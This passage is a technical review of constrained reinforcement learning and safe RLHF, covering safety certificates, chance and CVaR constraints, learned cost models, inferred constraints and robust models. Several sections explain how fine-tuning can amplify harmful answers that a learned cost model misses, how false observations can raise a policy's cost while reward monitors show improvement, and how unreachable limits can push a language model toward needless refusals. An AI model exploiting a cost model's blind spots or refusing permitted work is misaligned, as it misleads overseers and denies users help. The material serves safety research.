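The factor K grows as δ shrinks, and falls with the size of the training batches and of the test set. Chittepu and colleagues inflate both parts of it, by factors of 4 and 2, because training in effect compares many candidates on the same prompts. The finished model then answers the prompts set aside, the cost model scores the answers, and a t-test gives an upper bound on the average cost. If the bound is too high, the method returns "No Solution Found". (The printed algorithm compares the bound on the average cost with 0. For a negative τ, it should compare it with τ.)

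By the theorem, the method returns an infeasible model with probability at most δ if the sample mean is normally distributed. Relying on that assumption makes the method quasi-Seldonian by the standard that Thomas and colleagues set in 2019. The normal approximation is probably good with thousands of test prompts, unless a few very harmful answers make up most of the cost. Chittepu and colleagues also describe a version that uses Hoeffding's inequality, which requires bounded costs but not normality.

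The experiments used three small fine-tuned models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B. Thirty trials with the smallest model measured the failure rate, using δ = 0.1, τ = 0 and 1,000 resampled training prompts per trial. None of the 30 models was infeasible on a large held-out set. If the trials were independent, the failure rate is below about 9.5% with 95% confidence, which only just supports the promised limit of 10%. All 30 candidates passed the safety test, so the experiment shows that the stricter training constraint works but includes no case of the test rejecting an infeasible model.

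A second experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on LLaMA3.2-3B at five thresholds, using 72,000 prompts for training and 4,000 for the test. Both methods met thresholds of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12. Chittepu and colleagues ran one trial per threshold, which they acknowledge is too few to estimate a failure rate.

In a check that didn't use the cost model, GPT-4 compared HC-RLHF's and Safe RLHF's answers to 100 new prompts. It judged HC-RLHF's answer less harmful in 46 cases and more harmful in 29, with 25 ties. This favours HC-RLHF, but a difference of that size could be due to chance.

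The threshold is hard to interpret. Safe RLHF trains its cost model with extra terms that push the scores of harmful answers above 0 and those of harmless answers below it. HC-RLHF omits these terms and trains only on comparisons between answers. Adding the same number to every score wouldn't change any comparison, so the training doesn't tie a score of 0 to a particular level of harm. The certificate also assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Chittepu and colleagues note that users may rephrase harmful requests to evade detection, and that requests rare in training may become common.

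## Expected cost and the cost of a single run

A certificate that J_C(π) is at most 3 covers the average over many runs, and single runs can cost more. The courier that rides fast with probability 0.3 has an expected cost of exactly 3, but the cost of one run has a standard deviation of about 1.05. About 48% of its runs therefore cost more than 3, and roughly one in thirty costs more than 5. (A mixture policy can spread the costs even more widely.)

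In the more extreme example of the vehicle on the road, the best feasible policy slides into the ditch with probability 0.0524 at each step on the road. The vehicle therefore stays out of the ditch for 100 steps with probability 0.9476¹⁰⁰, or about 0.5%. The policy meets its limit of 0.45 even though the vehicle enters the ditch in almost every run.

*Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) makes this objection to limits on cumulative cost in general. Such a limit allows violations in every run if their total is small enough, but in driving even one collision with a pedestrian is unacceptable.

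### When an expected cost bounds the chance of harm

Let the cost be 1 in each unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, and let q_t be the probability that the agent is in an unsafe state at step t. The limit then says that

q₀ + γ q₁ + γ² q₂ + … ≤ d.

This bounds the probability of any unsafe visit up to step T, in three steps.

1. Drop the terms after step T. They are not negative, so the remaining sum is still at most d.
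2. Up to step T, every factor γ^t is at least γ^T. Hence γ^T (q₀ + … + q_T) ≤ d.
3. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Therefore

Pr[ any unsafe visit up to step T ] ≤ q₀ + … + q_T ≤ γ^(−T) d.

For γ = 0.99, T = 100 and d = 0.001, the bound is about 0.27%. For T = 500 it is 15%, and from T = 688 it is above 100% and therefore uninformative. The bound weakens as T grows because discounting gives later unsafe visits less weight in the expected cost. A policy that is safe until step 500 and then makes a single unsafe visit with probability 15% has an expected cost of just under 0.001, so no better bound can hold without further assumptions.

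In other problems the bound is far too cautious. For example, if each accident leaves a robot stuck in an unsafe state for 50 steps, the expected cost includes that accident dozens of times.

Chen and colleagues state a version without discounting. If the expected share of unsafe steps in a run of T + 1 steps is at most δ/(T + 1), the whole run is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. For 100 steps and δ = 0.01, this allows one unsafe step in 10,000. They also show that using this limit instead of directly limiting the probability of an unsafe run reduces the return by at most λδT/(T + 1), where λ is the optimal multiplier for the limit on the share. The loss arises because every unsafe step adds to the share, even in a run that has already failed, where further unsafe steps don't affect the probability.

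If the state includes a one-bit flag that switches on at the first unsafe visit, and the only cost is 1, charged at that moment, then the expected cost over a fixed number of steps without discounting is exactly the probability of any unsafe visit. When the policy can depend on the flag and the time step, the problem is an ordinary constrained MDP, which can be solved as a linear program and has no duality gap. For policies that depend only on the current state, Chen and colleagues prove that the gap is at most λδT/(T + 1).

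### Four couriers under stricter limits

One bit isn't enough when the harm depends on an accumulated total, such as a radiation dose. Let C be the total discounted cost of one run. Researchers use three main alternatives to a limit on its expectation:

- A chance constraint requires Pr[C > d] ≤ δ.
- A constraint on conditional value at risk (CVaR) requires the average cost of the worst share δ of runs to be at most d.
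- An almost-sure constraint requires C ≤ d with probability 1.

The table compares four couriers for d = 3 and δ = 0.05. A courier's return equals its cost, so the second column also gives the expected return.

| Courier | Expected cost | Runs above 3 | Average of the worst 5% | Highest possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rides fast with probability 0.3 | 3.00 | 48% | 5.3 | 10 |
| Rides fast with probability 0.15 | 1.50 | 5% | 3.4 | 10 |
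| Rides fast on trips 1, 2, 3 and 13 only | 2.99 | 0% | 2.99 | 2.99 |
| Always rides fast in 5% of runs, and otherwise copies the third courier | 3.34 | 5% | 10 | 10 |

The third courier keeps track of the cost it has already incurred, so it meets every limit and loses almost no return. The second courier has no memory and has to halve its speed to meet the chance constraint.

*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) describes a chance constraint as a stronger requirement than a limit on expected cost. The fourth courier is a counterexample when both use the same d, because it meets the chance constraint but has an expected cost above 3. Once a run is certain to exceed the limit, a chance constraint puts no further restriction on it, so the courier has no reason to slow down. A CVaR constraint rules this out. It also implies both of the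 other limits, since the average cost of the worst 5% of runs is at least the overall average, and would be above 3 if more than 5% of runs had costs above 3.

### Chance constraints

The occupancy measure does not determine the probability that C exceeds d. The randomising courier has the same occupancy measure as the courier that rides slow for twelve steps and fast from then on, but C exceeds 3 in many of the randomising courier's runs and in none of the other's. The linear program from the exact case therefore can't express a chance constraint, and the feasible set is generally not convex for policies that see only the current state.

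The remedy is to add the remaining budget to the state. The budget starts at d and falls by γ^t times the cost at each step. The state then shows whether a run has overspent, so the probability of overspending is again an expected cost. However, tracking the budget multiplies the number of states. Lu and Yi round the budget to a grid. They round the starting budget down and each deduction up, so a run that stays within the rounded budget also satisfies the original limit. With their settings, the courier needs about 3,840 budget levels at each of 95 steps. A second limit of the same size would raise this to about 15 million combinations of levels per step.

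This growth is a real obstacle, not just the result of poor design. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) summarises known results showing that finding exact solutions is NP-hard for every common type of constraint other than expectation, even if policies may randomise. It also gives what it describes as the first polynomial-time approximation for chance constraints. The algorithm finds a policy whose return is within ε of the best and whose cost exceeds the limit d by more than ε with probability at most δ + ε, where δ is the probability the constraint allows. If δ is one in a thousand, ε must be much smaller than that for the guarantee to mean much, and the running time grows as ε shrinks.

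Lu and Yi study a learner that doesn't know the transition probabilities but can query a simulator. For each state-action pair, it collects next states and forms a set of plausible transition probabilities. It then works backwards through the steps and, for each state and remaining budget, computes the highest probability of overspending that the set allows. One data set covers all policies in this way, including the one that the algorithm later picks. With high probability, the returned policy satisfies the original chance constraint exactly. The number of simulator queries is, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

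SA × [ 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²) ],

where ρ is a margin below the allowed probability δ. Lu and Yi prove a matching lower bound.

In this formula the margin adds to the work, whereas the feasibility margin ζ multiplied it in the bounds for expected cost. That doesn't make chance constraints easier. Lu and Yi compare the return only with the best policy that leaves a margin ρ in the rounded test, and note that the two kinds of margin aren't directly comparable. They also assume that each action has only a few possible next states, and that a planner can solve the constrained problem in the estimated model, though an appendix shows that solving it exactly is NP-hard. For neural network policies, a second algorithm tests its result on fresh runs and may return nothing.

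An easier method is to keep constraining the expected cost but set a very low limit. By Markov's inequality, Pr[C > d] is at most E[C]/d, so an expected cost of at most δd guarantees the chance constraint. For the courier, this limit is 0.15, and it reduces the return from the 2.99 that a courier with a memory can earn to 0.15.

The loss of reward can also be small. In Lu and Yi's test, a battery in a simulated power grid had to keep accumulated overloads below a threshold with probability 85%. The reward of the best policy under the converted limit was only 0.2% lower than that of the best policy they found under the chance constraint. The methods differed mainly in how much data they needed. With 5,000 samples per state-action pair, Lu and Yi's method found its best policy in all 60 trials. The method with the converted limit returned no policy at any sample size up to 10,000, because estimation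 error used up the small allowance.

### Conditional value at risk

A standard formula expresses CVaR as a minimisation over one extra number η:

CVaR_δ(C) = min over η of ( η + E[ max(0, C − η) ] / δ ).

For a fixed η, the expectation is the expected value of a cost that is charged at the end of the run and depends on the accumulated total. The problem for that η is therefore a linear program in the state space with budgets. A designer can solve it for a grid of η values and keep the best result.

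The feasible set as a whole is not convex, though. Suppose one policy always costs 3, and another costs 5 in 3% of runs and 0 in the rest. Both have a CVaR of 3 at the 5% level, so both satisfy a limit of 3. If a coin toss before each run chooses between them, 1.5% of runs cost 5 and about half cost 3. The worst 5% then average (1.5 × 5 + 3.5 × 3)/5 = 3.6, which exceeds the limit. Choosing at random among feasible policies, the standard fix for expected-cost constraints, can therefore produce an infeasible policy, and the duality gap can be positive.

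Learning algorithms have weaker guarantees for chance constraints. Many researchers use CVaR as a stand-in for the chance constraint. According to Lu and Yi, the proofs for such methods typically concern the stand-in, convergence in the limit, or local optima. They don't show from a finite amount of data that the policy meets the original chance constraint.

### Budgets that may never be exceeded

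A car with low average fuel consumption can still run out of fuel during a journey. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, require the cost accumulated so far to stay within a budget B at every step, with probability 1. If costs can't be negative, this is the same as an almost-sure limit on the total cost. The two constraints differ when costs can be negative, as when the car refuels.

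Their exact method has three steps:

1. Add the accumulated cost to the state.
2. In each state, remove every action that could, with any positive probability, push the total above B.
3. Solve what remains as an ordinary MDP, avoiding states in which no action is left.

The method needs no Lagrange multiplier, and the resulting policy doesn't have to randomise. If a feasible policy randomises between two actions, both must be safe in every outcome, so the agent can always take the one with the higher return.

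The computation can still be very slow. Suppose at each step the agent may pack an item, whose value is the reward and whose weight is the cost. This is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, and it needs only one state and two actions. With two budgets, even finding a feasible policy is NP-hard. The problem is hard because the number of different total costs the agent can reach may double with every step. If costs are small whole numbers, there are few totals and the exact method is fast.

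Otherwise, McMahan and Zhu round each cost down to a multiple of ε/H, where H is the number of steps in a run. The resulting policy earns at least the optimal return and exceeds the budget by at most ε. In their experiments on random knapsack problems, the exact method took about a minute for 15 steps. A version that may exceed the budget by up to 10% took about two seconds for 100 steps.

The designer can rule out overspending by solving for a budget of B − ε, as in constraint tightening. But the best return can now change sharply when the budget changes slightly. For example, if each fast ride uses exactly one unit, lowering the budget from 3 to 2.99 reduces the number of fast rides allowed from three to two. McMahan and Zhu found little difference between the two versions on their random problems, although the loss can be large in the worst case.

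A constraint that must hold with probability 1 is also hard to meet when the agent doesn't fully control the cost. If the vehicle on the road also had a one-in-a-million chance of sliding into the ditch when driving slowly, no policy would be certain to avoid the ditch, and the feasible set would be empty. Data can't show that the probability of a violation is zero either, since n runs without a violation only bound it below about 3/n at 95% confidence.

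### Limits at every state

An expected cost also averages over starting states. Suppose a robot has a 90% chance of starting in an open room, where its cost is 0, and a 10% chance of starting beside a staircase, where its cost is 30. Its expected cost is 3.

*Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) therefore requires the expected cost to be at most d from every starting state where some policy can achieve this. Some states have no such policy. For example, a car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, so it will hit an obstacle 30 metres ahead under any policy.

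The algorithm uses a neural network λ(s) to give each state its own Lagrange multiplier. Where the limit can't be met, the multiplier keeps growing, so a very large value marks a state as infeasible. The cut-off for "very large" is a rule of thumb, and the method assumes strong duality. In general, each starting state has its own occupancy measure, and no single table makes the costs from all starting states linear. If the policy may remember where the run started, the table can include the starting state, and the problem becomes a larger linear program.

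Ma and colleagues limit the expected cost from each starting state, and claim that this earns at least as much reward as limiting the average across starting states. When every starting state is feasible, the best return under their limits can at most equal the best return under the average limit, because they prove that any policy that meets the limit from every state also meets it on average. Each of their limits still applies to an expectation, so a single run from a "safe" state may cost far more than the limit d.

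Another option is to limit the probability of being in each state at each step. El Chamie and Açıkmeşe (2015), in *Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with State Constraints*, give the example of search vehicles that must not enter certain disaster zones too often. These limits are not convex in the policy, because the probability at step t depends on the product of all earlier decisions. If the starting distribution is known, a table with an entry for every step makes them linear. El Chamie and Açıkmeşe use linear programming to find a policy that doesn't depend on the starting distribution, along with a lower bound on its return. A limit of 0.1% at each of 100 steps still allows up to a 10% chance of at least one visit.

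### Policies that don't toss coins

Optimal policies under expected-cost limits usually randomise, which is awkward in practice. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. Deterministic policies are more predictable and make it easier for several agents to coordinate.

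The return lost by requiring a deterministic policy depends on what information the policy uses. In the road example, the best feasible deterministic policy that uses only the current state has a return of 5, compared with 7.28 with randomisation. A deterministic policy that also tracks the step count can drive slowly for six steps and fast from then on, which gives a return of 7.22 and an expected cost of 0.44.

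Finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even with a single expected-cost limit. Provided that rewards aren't enormous, McMahan's 2024 algorithm finds a policy in polynomial time that always meets the limit and whose return is arbitrarily close to the best possible. It inverts the problem, minimising expected cost subject to a required return. The algorithm adds a required future return to each state, and each action also sets the required returns for the possible next states. It rounds these requirements to limit their number. Because it rounds returns and not costs, the rounding errors reduce the return by at most ε and don't affect feasibility. The time bound grows as H⁷S⁵A/ε³, so doubling the length of a run, H, multiplies the bound by 128.

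This works for a single limit on the expected cost, the almost-sure cost or the running total. It can't extend to chance constraints or to two limits at once, because even finding a feasible deterministic policy is then NP-hard. The 2025 algorithm covers these cases for a fixed number of constraints, but only by allowing each limit to be exceeded by up to ε. The lay summary of *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* describes a vehicle with three kinds of limit: a fuel budget it may never exceed, a limit on expected CO₂ emissions, and a limit on the probability of heavy wear.

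### Whether one collision is too many

Expected costs are much easier to combine than the alternatives. A second expected-cost limit adds one row to a linear program, while a second hard budget can make finding any feasible policy intractable. Expected costs also add up across vehicles and across stages of a task, even when accidents are correlated. If each of a thousand vehicles has at most 0.001 expected collisions a year, the fleet has at most one expected collision a year. A city that wants fewer injuries overall has good reason to limit the fleet's expected collisions.

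If the objection that one collision is too many means that the probability of a collision must be zero, there is probably no feasible policy on real roads. If it means that the probability must be tiny, the flag for the first unsafe visit lets us write that requirement as a tiny limit on an expected cost. So for single catastrophic events, the objection is a good argument against generous limits and against trading collisions off with minor infractions, but not against constraining an expected cost.

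The case for limiting the cost of each run is stronger when harm builds up and then crosses a threshold. A patient who receives too much radiation gains nothing from the low doses of other patients, so the limit should apply to each course of treatment rather than to the average dose. The extra computation may also be modest, since the accumulated total takes few values when there is one budget and doses are in whole units.

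## From a satisfied constraint to a safe system

Suppose a programmer mistakenly attaches the courier's cost to slow rides instead of fast ones. A courier that rides fast all day then has an expected cost of 0, training converges, and the finished policy passes every test of J_C(π) ≤ d. The theorems still hold, because they apply to whatever cost function, transition probabilities and limit the designer supplies. Whether the courier is safe depends on how well these match the world.

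### A cost learned from people's judgements

A robot can count collisions, but nobody can write down a formula for harmful text, so developers of language models train a cost function on human labels. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, did this for the method that HC-RLHF later extended with a safety test. Crowdworkers labelled each answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They also compared answers to the same prompt, ranking them separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model C from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. If the crowdworkers ranked answer y as more harmful than answer y′, the cost model's training loss for the pair is

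−ln σ( C(y) − C(y′) ) − ln σ( s C(y) ) − ln σ( s′ C(y′) ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and s and s′ are +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The first term pushes the score of y above that of y′. The other two push harmful answers above 0 and harmless ones below it. With both models trained, fine-tuning becomes a constrained MDP, as *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) explains.

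Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to score at most 0. They considered this too difficult for reinforcement learning, so they instead required the average score to be at most −m, where m is a margin the developer chooses. Negative scores can offset positive ones in an average. If 80% of answers score −1 and 20% score +4, the average is 0. The model then meets a limit of 0 even though a fifth of its answers are harmful and the cost model correctly identifies every one.

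A larger margin m lowers the possible share of harmful answers, but that share can still be large. If no harmless answer scores below −B and the average score is −m or less, up to 1 − m/B of the answers can be harmful. For B = 10 and m = 5, that is 50%.

The cost model also makes mistakes. Let C* be the true harm of an answer. Then

E[C*] = E[C] + E[C* − C],

where all the averages are over answers from the fine-tuned model. The training algorithm controls only the first term on the right. The second is the cost model's average error on answers that don't exist until fine-tuning has produced them.

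On test data, Dai and colleagues' cost models matched the crowdworkers' rankings in 70% to 76% of cases and their safety labels in 85% to 96%. The crowdworkers agreed with one another on safety only about 67% of the time. These figures come from answers given by earlier models. Fine-tuning makes answers with a high reward and a low learned cost more common, including harmful answers that the cost model misses.

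For example, suppose the original model gives one harmful answer once in a thousand attempts, and the cost model scores every answer as equally harmless. The cost model is then right about 99.9% of the original model's answers. But if the harmful answer's reward is 1 higher than that of the others and the KL penalty has weight β = 0.1, ideal fine-tuning multiplies its odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the fine-tuned model gives it 96% of the time. The Lagrange multiplier can't prevent this, because all the answers have the same learned cost.

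Dai and colleagues reduced this risk by repeating the process over three rounds. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the current model to find prompts that produced harmful answers. Crowdworkers then labelled new answers, and the researchers trained the reward and cost models on those labels. On a set of evaluation prompts, crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the starting model's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's.

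This is strong evidence of improvement, and better evidence than a low learned cost because people judged the answers. But it covers single exchanges rather than long conversations, and any harm that crowdworkers tend to overlook would be missing from both the training labels and the evaluation.

Safe RLHF has no proof of feasibility, and the safety test that Chittepu and colleagues added to it covers only the learned cost. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to prompts with images, updates its multiplier from a moving average of the cost model's scores. A harmful answer that the cost model scores as harmless therefore does not raise the multiplier.

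*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) connects the learned cost to the true one by assuming that a true cost c* exists and that people judge y more harmful than y′ with probability σ(c*(y) − c*(y′)). With enough comparisons, a learner can then recover differences in true cost. But if people consistently fail to notice some danger, the c* that fits their judgements omits it too.

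Later methods mostly change how developers state or enforce the constraint. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average, and SafeDPO replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. The paper's method, LARA, leaves the model's weights unchanged and trades reward against cost as the model generates its answer. Constraining the distribution addresses the averaging problem, but none of these changes makes the judgements of harm more accurate.

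### Limits inferred from safe behaviour

A designer can sometimes avoid writing or learning a cost function. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) starts from several policies already known to be safe, such as those of careful drivers with different destinations. The drivers share the same constraints, but the designer knows neither the constraints nor each driver's goal.

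The method describes behaviour by features, which are measurable quantities such as speed or distance to the next car. Let f(π) be the list of expected discounted totals of the features under policy π. Suppose each unknown cost is a weighted sum of the features, with weights φ, so that J_C(π) = φ · f(π). Now take a new policy whose feature totals are a weighted average of the demonstrators' totals:

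f(π) = w₁ f(π₁) + … + w_k f(π_k),

where the weights w are non-negative and add up to 1. Multiplying both sides by φ gives

J_C(π) = w₁ J_C(π₁) + … + w_k J_C(π_k) ≤ d,

because every demonstrator's cost is at most d. The argument works for any φ and d. The new policy therefore satisfies every constraint of this form that all the demonstrators satisfy, including constraints that nobody has thought of.

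Suppose the features are a courier's discounted totals of fast rides by day and by night. Three safe couriers have totals of (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and the hidden rule is that a courier's cost, the day total plus twice the night total, must not exceed 2. A new courier with totals (1, 0.5) is halfway between the first two, and its cost is exactly 2. A courier with totals (1.5, 0.5) is outside the triangle formed by the three safe couriers, and its cost is 2.5.

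In general, the averages form the convex hull of the demonstrators' feature totals, the smallest convex set that contains them all. The algorithm, CoCoRL, computes the flat faces of this hull and uses them as the limits of an ordinary constrained MDP. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set would be safe without further information, because for any policy outside the hull there are constraints that every demonstrator satisfies but the policy violates.

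The CoCoRL paper also shows why a designer shouldn't infer a reward function from the demonstrations and maximise it. Some policies that maximise the inferred reward can be unsafe, as with the courier at a penalty of 1. In the paper's gridworlds and driving simulation, CoCoRL learned safe behaviour, while methods based on inferred rewards often learned unsafe policies.

The premises are still demanding:

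- The demonstrators must really satisfy the limits. If one of the drivers habitually speeds, the hull includes that speeding.
- The features must capture the harm. If the couriers ride fast at night only when the road is dry, and no feature records ice, a new courier can have the same feature totals while riding fast on ice.
- The new policy must face the same transition probabilities and starting states as the demonstrators.

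In a problem with finitely many states and actions, the designer can treat every state-action pair as a separate feature, so that any cost function is a weighted sum of features. But the share of time a new policy spends in each pair must then be a weighted average of the demonstrators' shares, with the same weights for every pair. This leaves little room for new behaviour unless there are very many demonstrators.

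If the designer has to estimate the feature totals from sampled runs, the guarantee weakens to ε-feasibility with high probability, and the number of runs grows as 1/ε². (The printed bound also grows as 1/(1 − γ). It should probably be 1/(1 − γ)², since the total for a single run can be as large as 1/(1 − γ).)

With exact totals, having too few demonstrations reduces only the return. If the demonstrators behave optimally for rewards drawn from the same distribution as the new tasks, this loss disappears as the number of demonstrations grows. For six features, 20 constraints and a 5% chance of failure, the bound on the number needed is about two million, ignoring constants. Still, with little data the hull errs on the side of safety by forbidding too much, whereas a learned cost may also permit too much.

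### When the environment differs from the model

A correct cost function gives the wrong total if the real transitions differ from the model's. Let η be the largest total variation distance between the real and modelled next-state distributions, over all states and actions. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. If costs are between 0 and 1, the resulting change in expected cost has a simple bound.

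1. Imagine running the policy in both environments side by side, with the random draws matched as closely as possible. While both runs are in the same state, the next step separates them with probability at most η.
2. By step t, they have therefore separated with probability at most tη.
3. Until they separate, their costs are equal. Afterwards, they differ by at most 1 per step. The expected costs at step t therefore differ by at most tη.
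4. Adding up the discounted differences gives

| real expected cost − modelled expected cost | ≤ η ( γ + 2γ² + 3γ³ + … ) = γη / (1 − γ)².

For γ = 0.99 and η = 0.001, this is 9.9, and the largest possible cost is 100. An error of 0.001 per step can shift the total cost by almost a tenth of its range.

The bound is nearly attainable. Suppose a robot works on a platform that the model treats as permanent. The real platform collapses with probability 0.001 at each step, and every step after the collapse has a cost of 1. The expected cost is 0 in the model and about 9.0 in reality.

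The bound can also be far too pessimistic. When the probability of sliding on the road was 12% per fast step instead of the modelled 10%, the expected cost of driving fast half the time rose by about 0.08, but the bound for that error is 1.8. The bound is so much larger because it allows for permanent damage, while the vehicle leaves the ditch after one step. If a designer compensated by tightening the limit of 0.45 by 1.8, no policy would be feasible.

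To keep the bound below 0.1 when γ = 0.99, η must be at most about 0.00001. By the 3/n rule, it takes about 300,000 observations of a state-action pair to rule out, with 95% confidence, a single unmodelled event of that probability there. Collecting that many may be realistic for a machine with a few dozen states, but not for a car in a city.

### Requiring the limit to hold in every plausible environment

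Instead of relying on one model, a designer can use a robust constrained MDP, which judges each policy by its worst case over a set of plausible models. If the set allows the transition probabilities of each state-action pair to vary independently, theorists call it rectangular. The worst-case cost of a fixed policy then satisfies

V(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) [ C(s, a) + γ max Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ],

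where the maximum is over the plausible probabilities for that state and action. A computer can solve these equations by repeated substitution, as for a single model.

In the road example, suppose we know only that the probability of sliding lies between 8% and 12%. The policy must then satisfy the limit even at 12%, which lowers the probability of driving fast from 0.524 to 0.436. If the true probability is 10%, this caution reduces the return from 7.28 to about 6.91.

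Here 12% is the worst case for both return and cost. When the worst cases differ, the usual duality argument may fail because return and cost are linear in two different occupancy measures. Early work such as *Lyapunov Robust Constrained-MDPs* (2021) carried strong duality over from the ordinary problem. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Miao and Zou, 2022) showed that the occupancy measures of policies under their worst-case models may not form a convex set. The proof by Paternain and colleagues requires that convexity.

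The counterexample in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* shows how a gap arises. An agent earns 1 per step in room A and nothing in room B. At each step in A, it can stay or try the door to B, which opens with an unknown probability between 25% and 75%. From B, it returns to A at the next step. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.5 and the agent must spend an expected discounted total of at least 0.1 steps in B. (The paper requires 1, but no policy can guarantee more than about 0.22.) The worst case for the return is a door that opens 75% of the time, because the agent then leaves A more often, while the worst case for the requirement is one that opens 25% of the time.

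The best stationary policy tries the door 42% of the time and guarantees a return of 1.727, while the best bound from multipliers is 1.755. An agent can achieve a worst-case return of 1.755 by tossing a biased coin before the run. With probability 0.45 it then tries the door at every opportunity, and otherwise it never does. Its worst-case total in B is 0.1.

In an ordinary constrained MDP, some stationary policy would match this mixture, but here which stationary policy matches it depends on the door's actual stiffness. Allowing mixtures closes the gap whenever there is a positive feasibility margin, because the worst case of an average is never worse than the average of the worst cases. The graph of the best return against the limit is then concave again.

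Closing the gap still doesn't make the problem easy. With one model, the penalised problem is an ordinary MDP with reward r − λC, but when r and C have different worst cases, no single MDP represents it. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) shows that following the gradient of the penalised objective can lead to a bad policy where the reward and constraint gradients cancel. It proposes an algorithm that follows only one of the two gradients at a time, and proves that this algorithm finds a near-optimal policy after about 1/ε⁴ policy evaluations. *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) lists this result among the field's explicit guarantees.

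The proof was wrong, and Kitamura and colleagues have withdrawn the main result in an erratum. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) shows that the proof can't be repaired in general. It gives an example with three states and two possible models, in which one policy has a worst-case cost of 0.505 and every small change to that policy raises the cost, although another policy achieves 0.1. An algorithm that starts at the first policy and takes small steps never moves far from it.

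They also prove that, with several cost limits, finding a near-optimal robust policy and deciding whether any feasible policy exists are both NP-hard, even if the set of models is rectangular. With a single cost and a rectangular set, deciding feasibility is easier, because the designer can efficiently compute the lowest achievable worst-case cost and compare it with the limit.

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization* also had to correct its theorem after reviewers' discussion revealed an error in the first version. In the corrected theorem, the allowances for excess cost and lost return each include a term proportional to the largest total variation distance between two models in the set. More training doesn't remove this term, so the guarantee is weakest when the designer is least sure of the model. In a gridworld experiment, the method still learned a longer route that was safe on slippery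 ground. CRPO, trained without allowing for slipping, chose a shorter route that was unsafe there.

These corrections are a good reason to check the finished policy directly, which the equations for V allow when the set is rectangular.

### When the agent misreads its surroundings

The cost also changes if the environment behaves as modelled but the agent sees it wrongly. Let ν(o | s) be the probability that the agent observes o when the true state is s. It then behaves in state s according to

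π_ν(a | s) = Σ_o ν(o | s) π(a | o),

and a certificate for π doesn't apply to π_ν.

Suppose 30% of a courier's trips are on ice, regardless of what it does. A fast ride on ice has a cost of 1, every other ride has a cost of 0, and the limit on the expected discounted cost is 1. With γ = 0.9, the courier can ride fast on every dry trip and a third of the icy ones, for a total cost of 1 and a return of 8. If its sensor reports ice as dry road 10% of the time, the total cost rises to 1.2. If an attacker makes every road look dry, the total cost rises to 3 and the return to 10.

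Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, found that the optimal policies for many constrained problems are unsafe under carefully designed false observations. Attacks developed for ordinary reinforcement learning did not always work, so they proposed two others, one that maximises cost and one that maximises reward. The reward attack can succeed because, as with the courier, an optimal policy often gives up reward to stay exactly at its limit, and false observations that win back the reward also bring back the cost. An operator who monitors only the reward would see an improvement. Liu, Guo and colleagues also proposed a training method to make policies more robust to such attacks.

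### Limits that no policy can meet

So far, at least one policy has always been able to meet the limit. If each slow ride instead has a cost of 0.4, the courier's total cost is at least 4, so no policy can meet a limit of 3.

A linear-programming solver would report that the problem has no solution, but a primal-dual algorithm may finish without warning. If λ starts at 0 and the step size is 0.1, the courier rides fast for three rounds, until λ has passed 1.67, and rides slowly from then on. λ then increases by 0.1 per round forever, and the average cost falls towards 4. If λ were capped at 1, the algorithm would return a policy of always riding fast, at a cost of 10.

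The dual function D(λ), where λ is the multiplier, can reveal the problem because no feasible policy's return can exceed it. For this courier, D(λ) is negative once λ exceeds about 1.43, but no policy has a return below 0, so no feasible policy exists. This check requires an accurate solution to the penalised problem, since an algorithm that misses the best penalised policy underestimates D.

The usual ceiling on λ doesn't help here, because its formula requires a positive feasibility margin.

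The algorithm printed in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization* switches between raising reward and lowering cost, and saves a policy only when it passes the constraint check within a tolerance. If the tolerance is large enough, the saved policy may exceed the limit. If no policy passes, the algorithm has nothing to return. A Seldonian algorithm would usually return "No Solution Found" in that case, which could also mean that it had too little data.

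For a language model, an unreachable limit could lead to needless refusals. *Safe RLHF-V* divides its combined training objective by 1 + λ, so helpfulness has a weight of 1/(1 + λ). As λ grows, this weight approaches 0 and training focuses almost entirely on lowering the learned cost. Dai and colleagues note that a refusal can count as safe while being unhelpful.

CoCoRL avoids the problem altogether. Its limits are always achievable because the convex hull contains the demonstrators' own behaviour.

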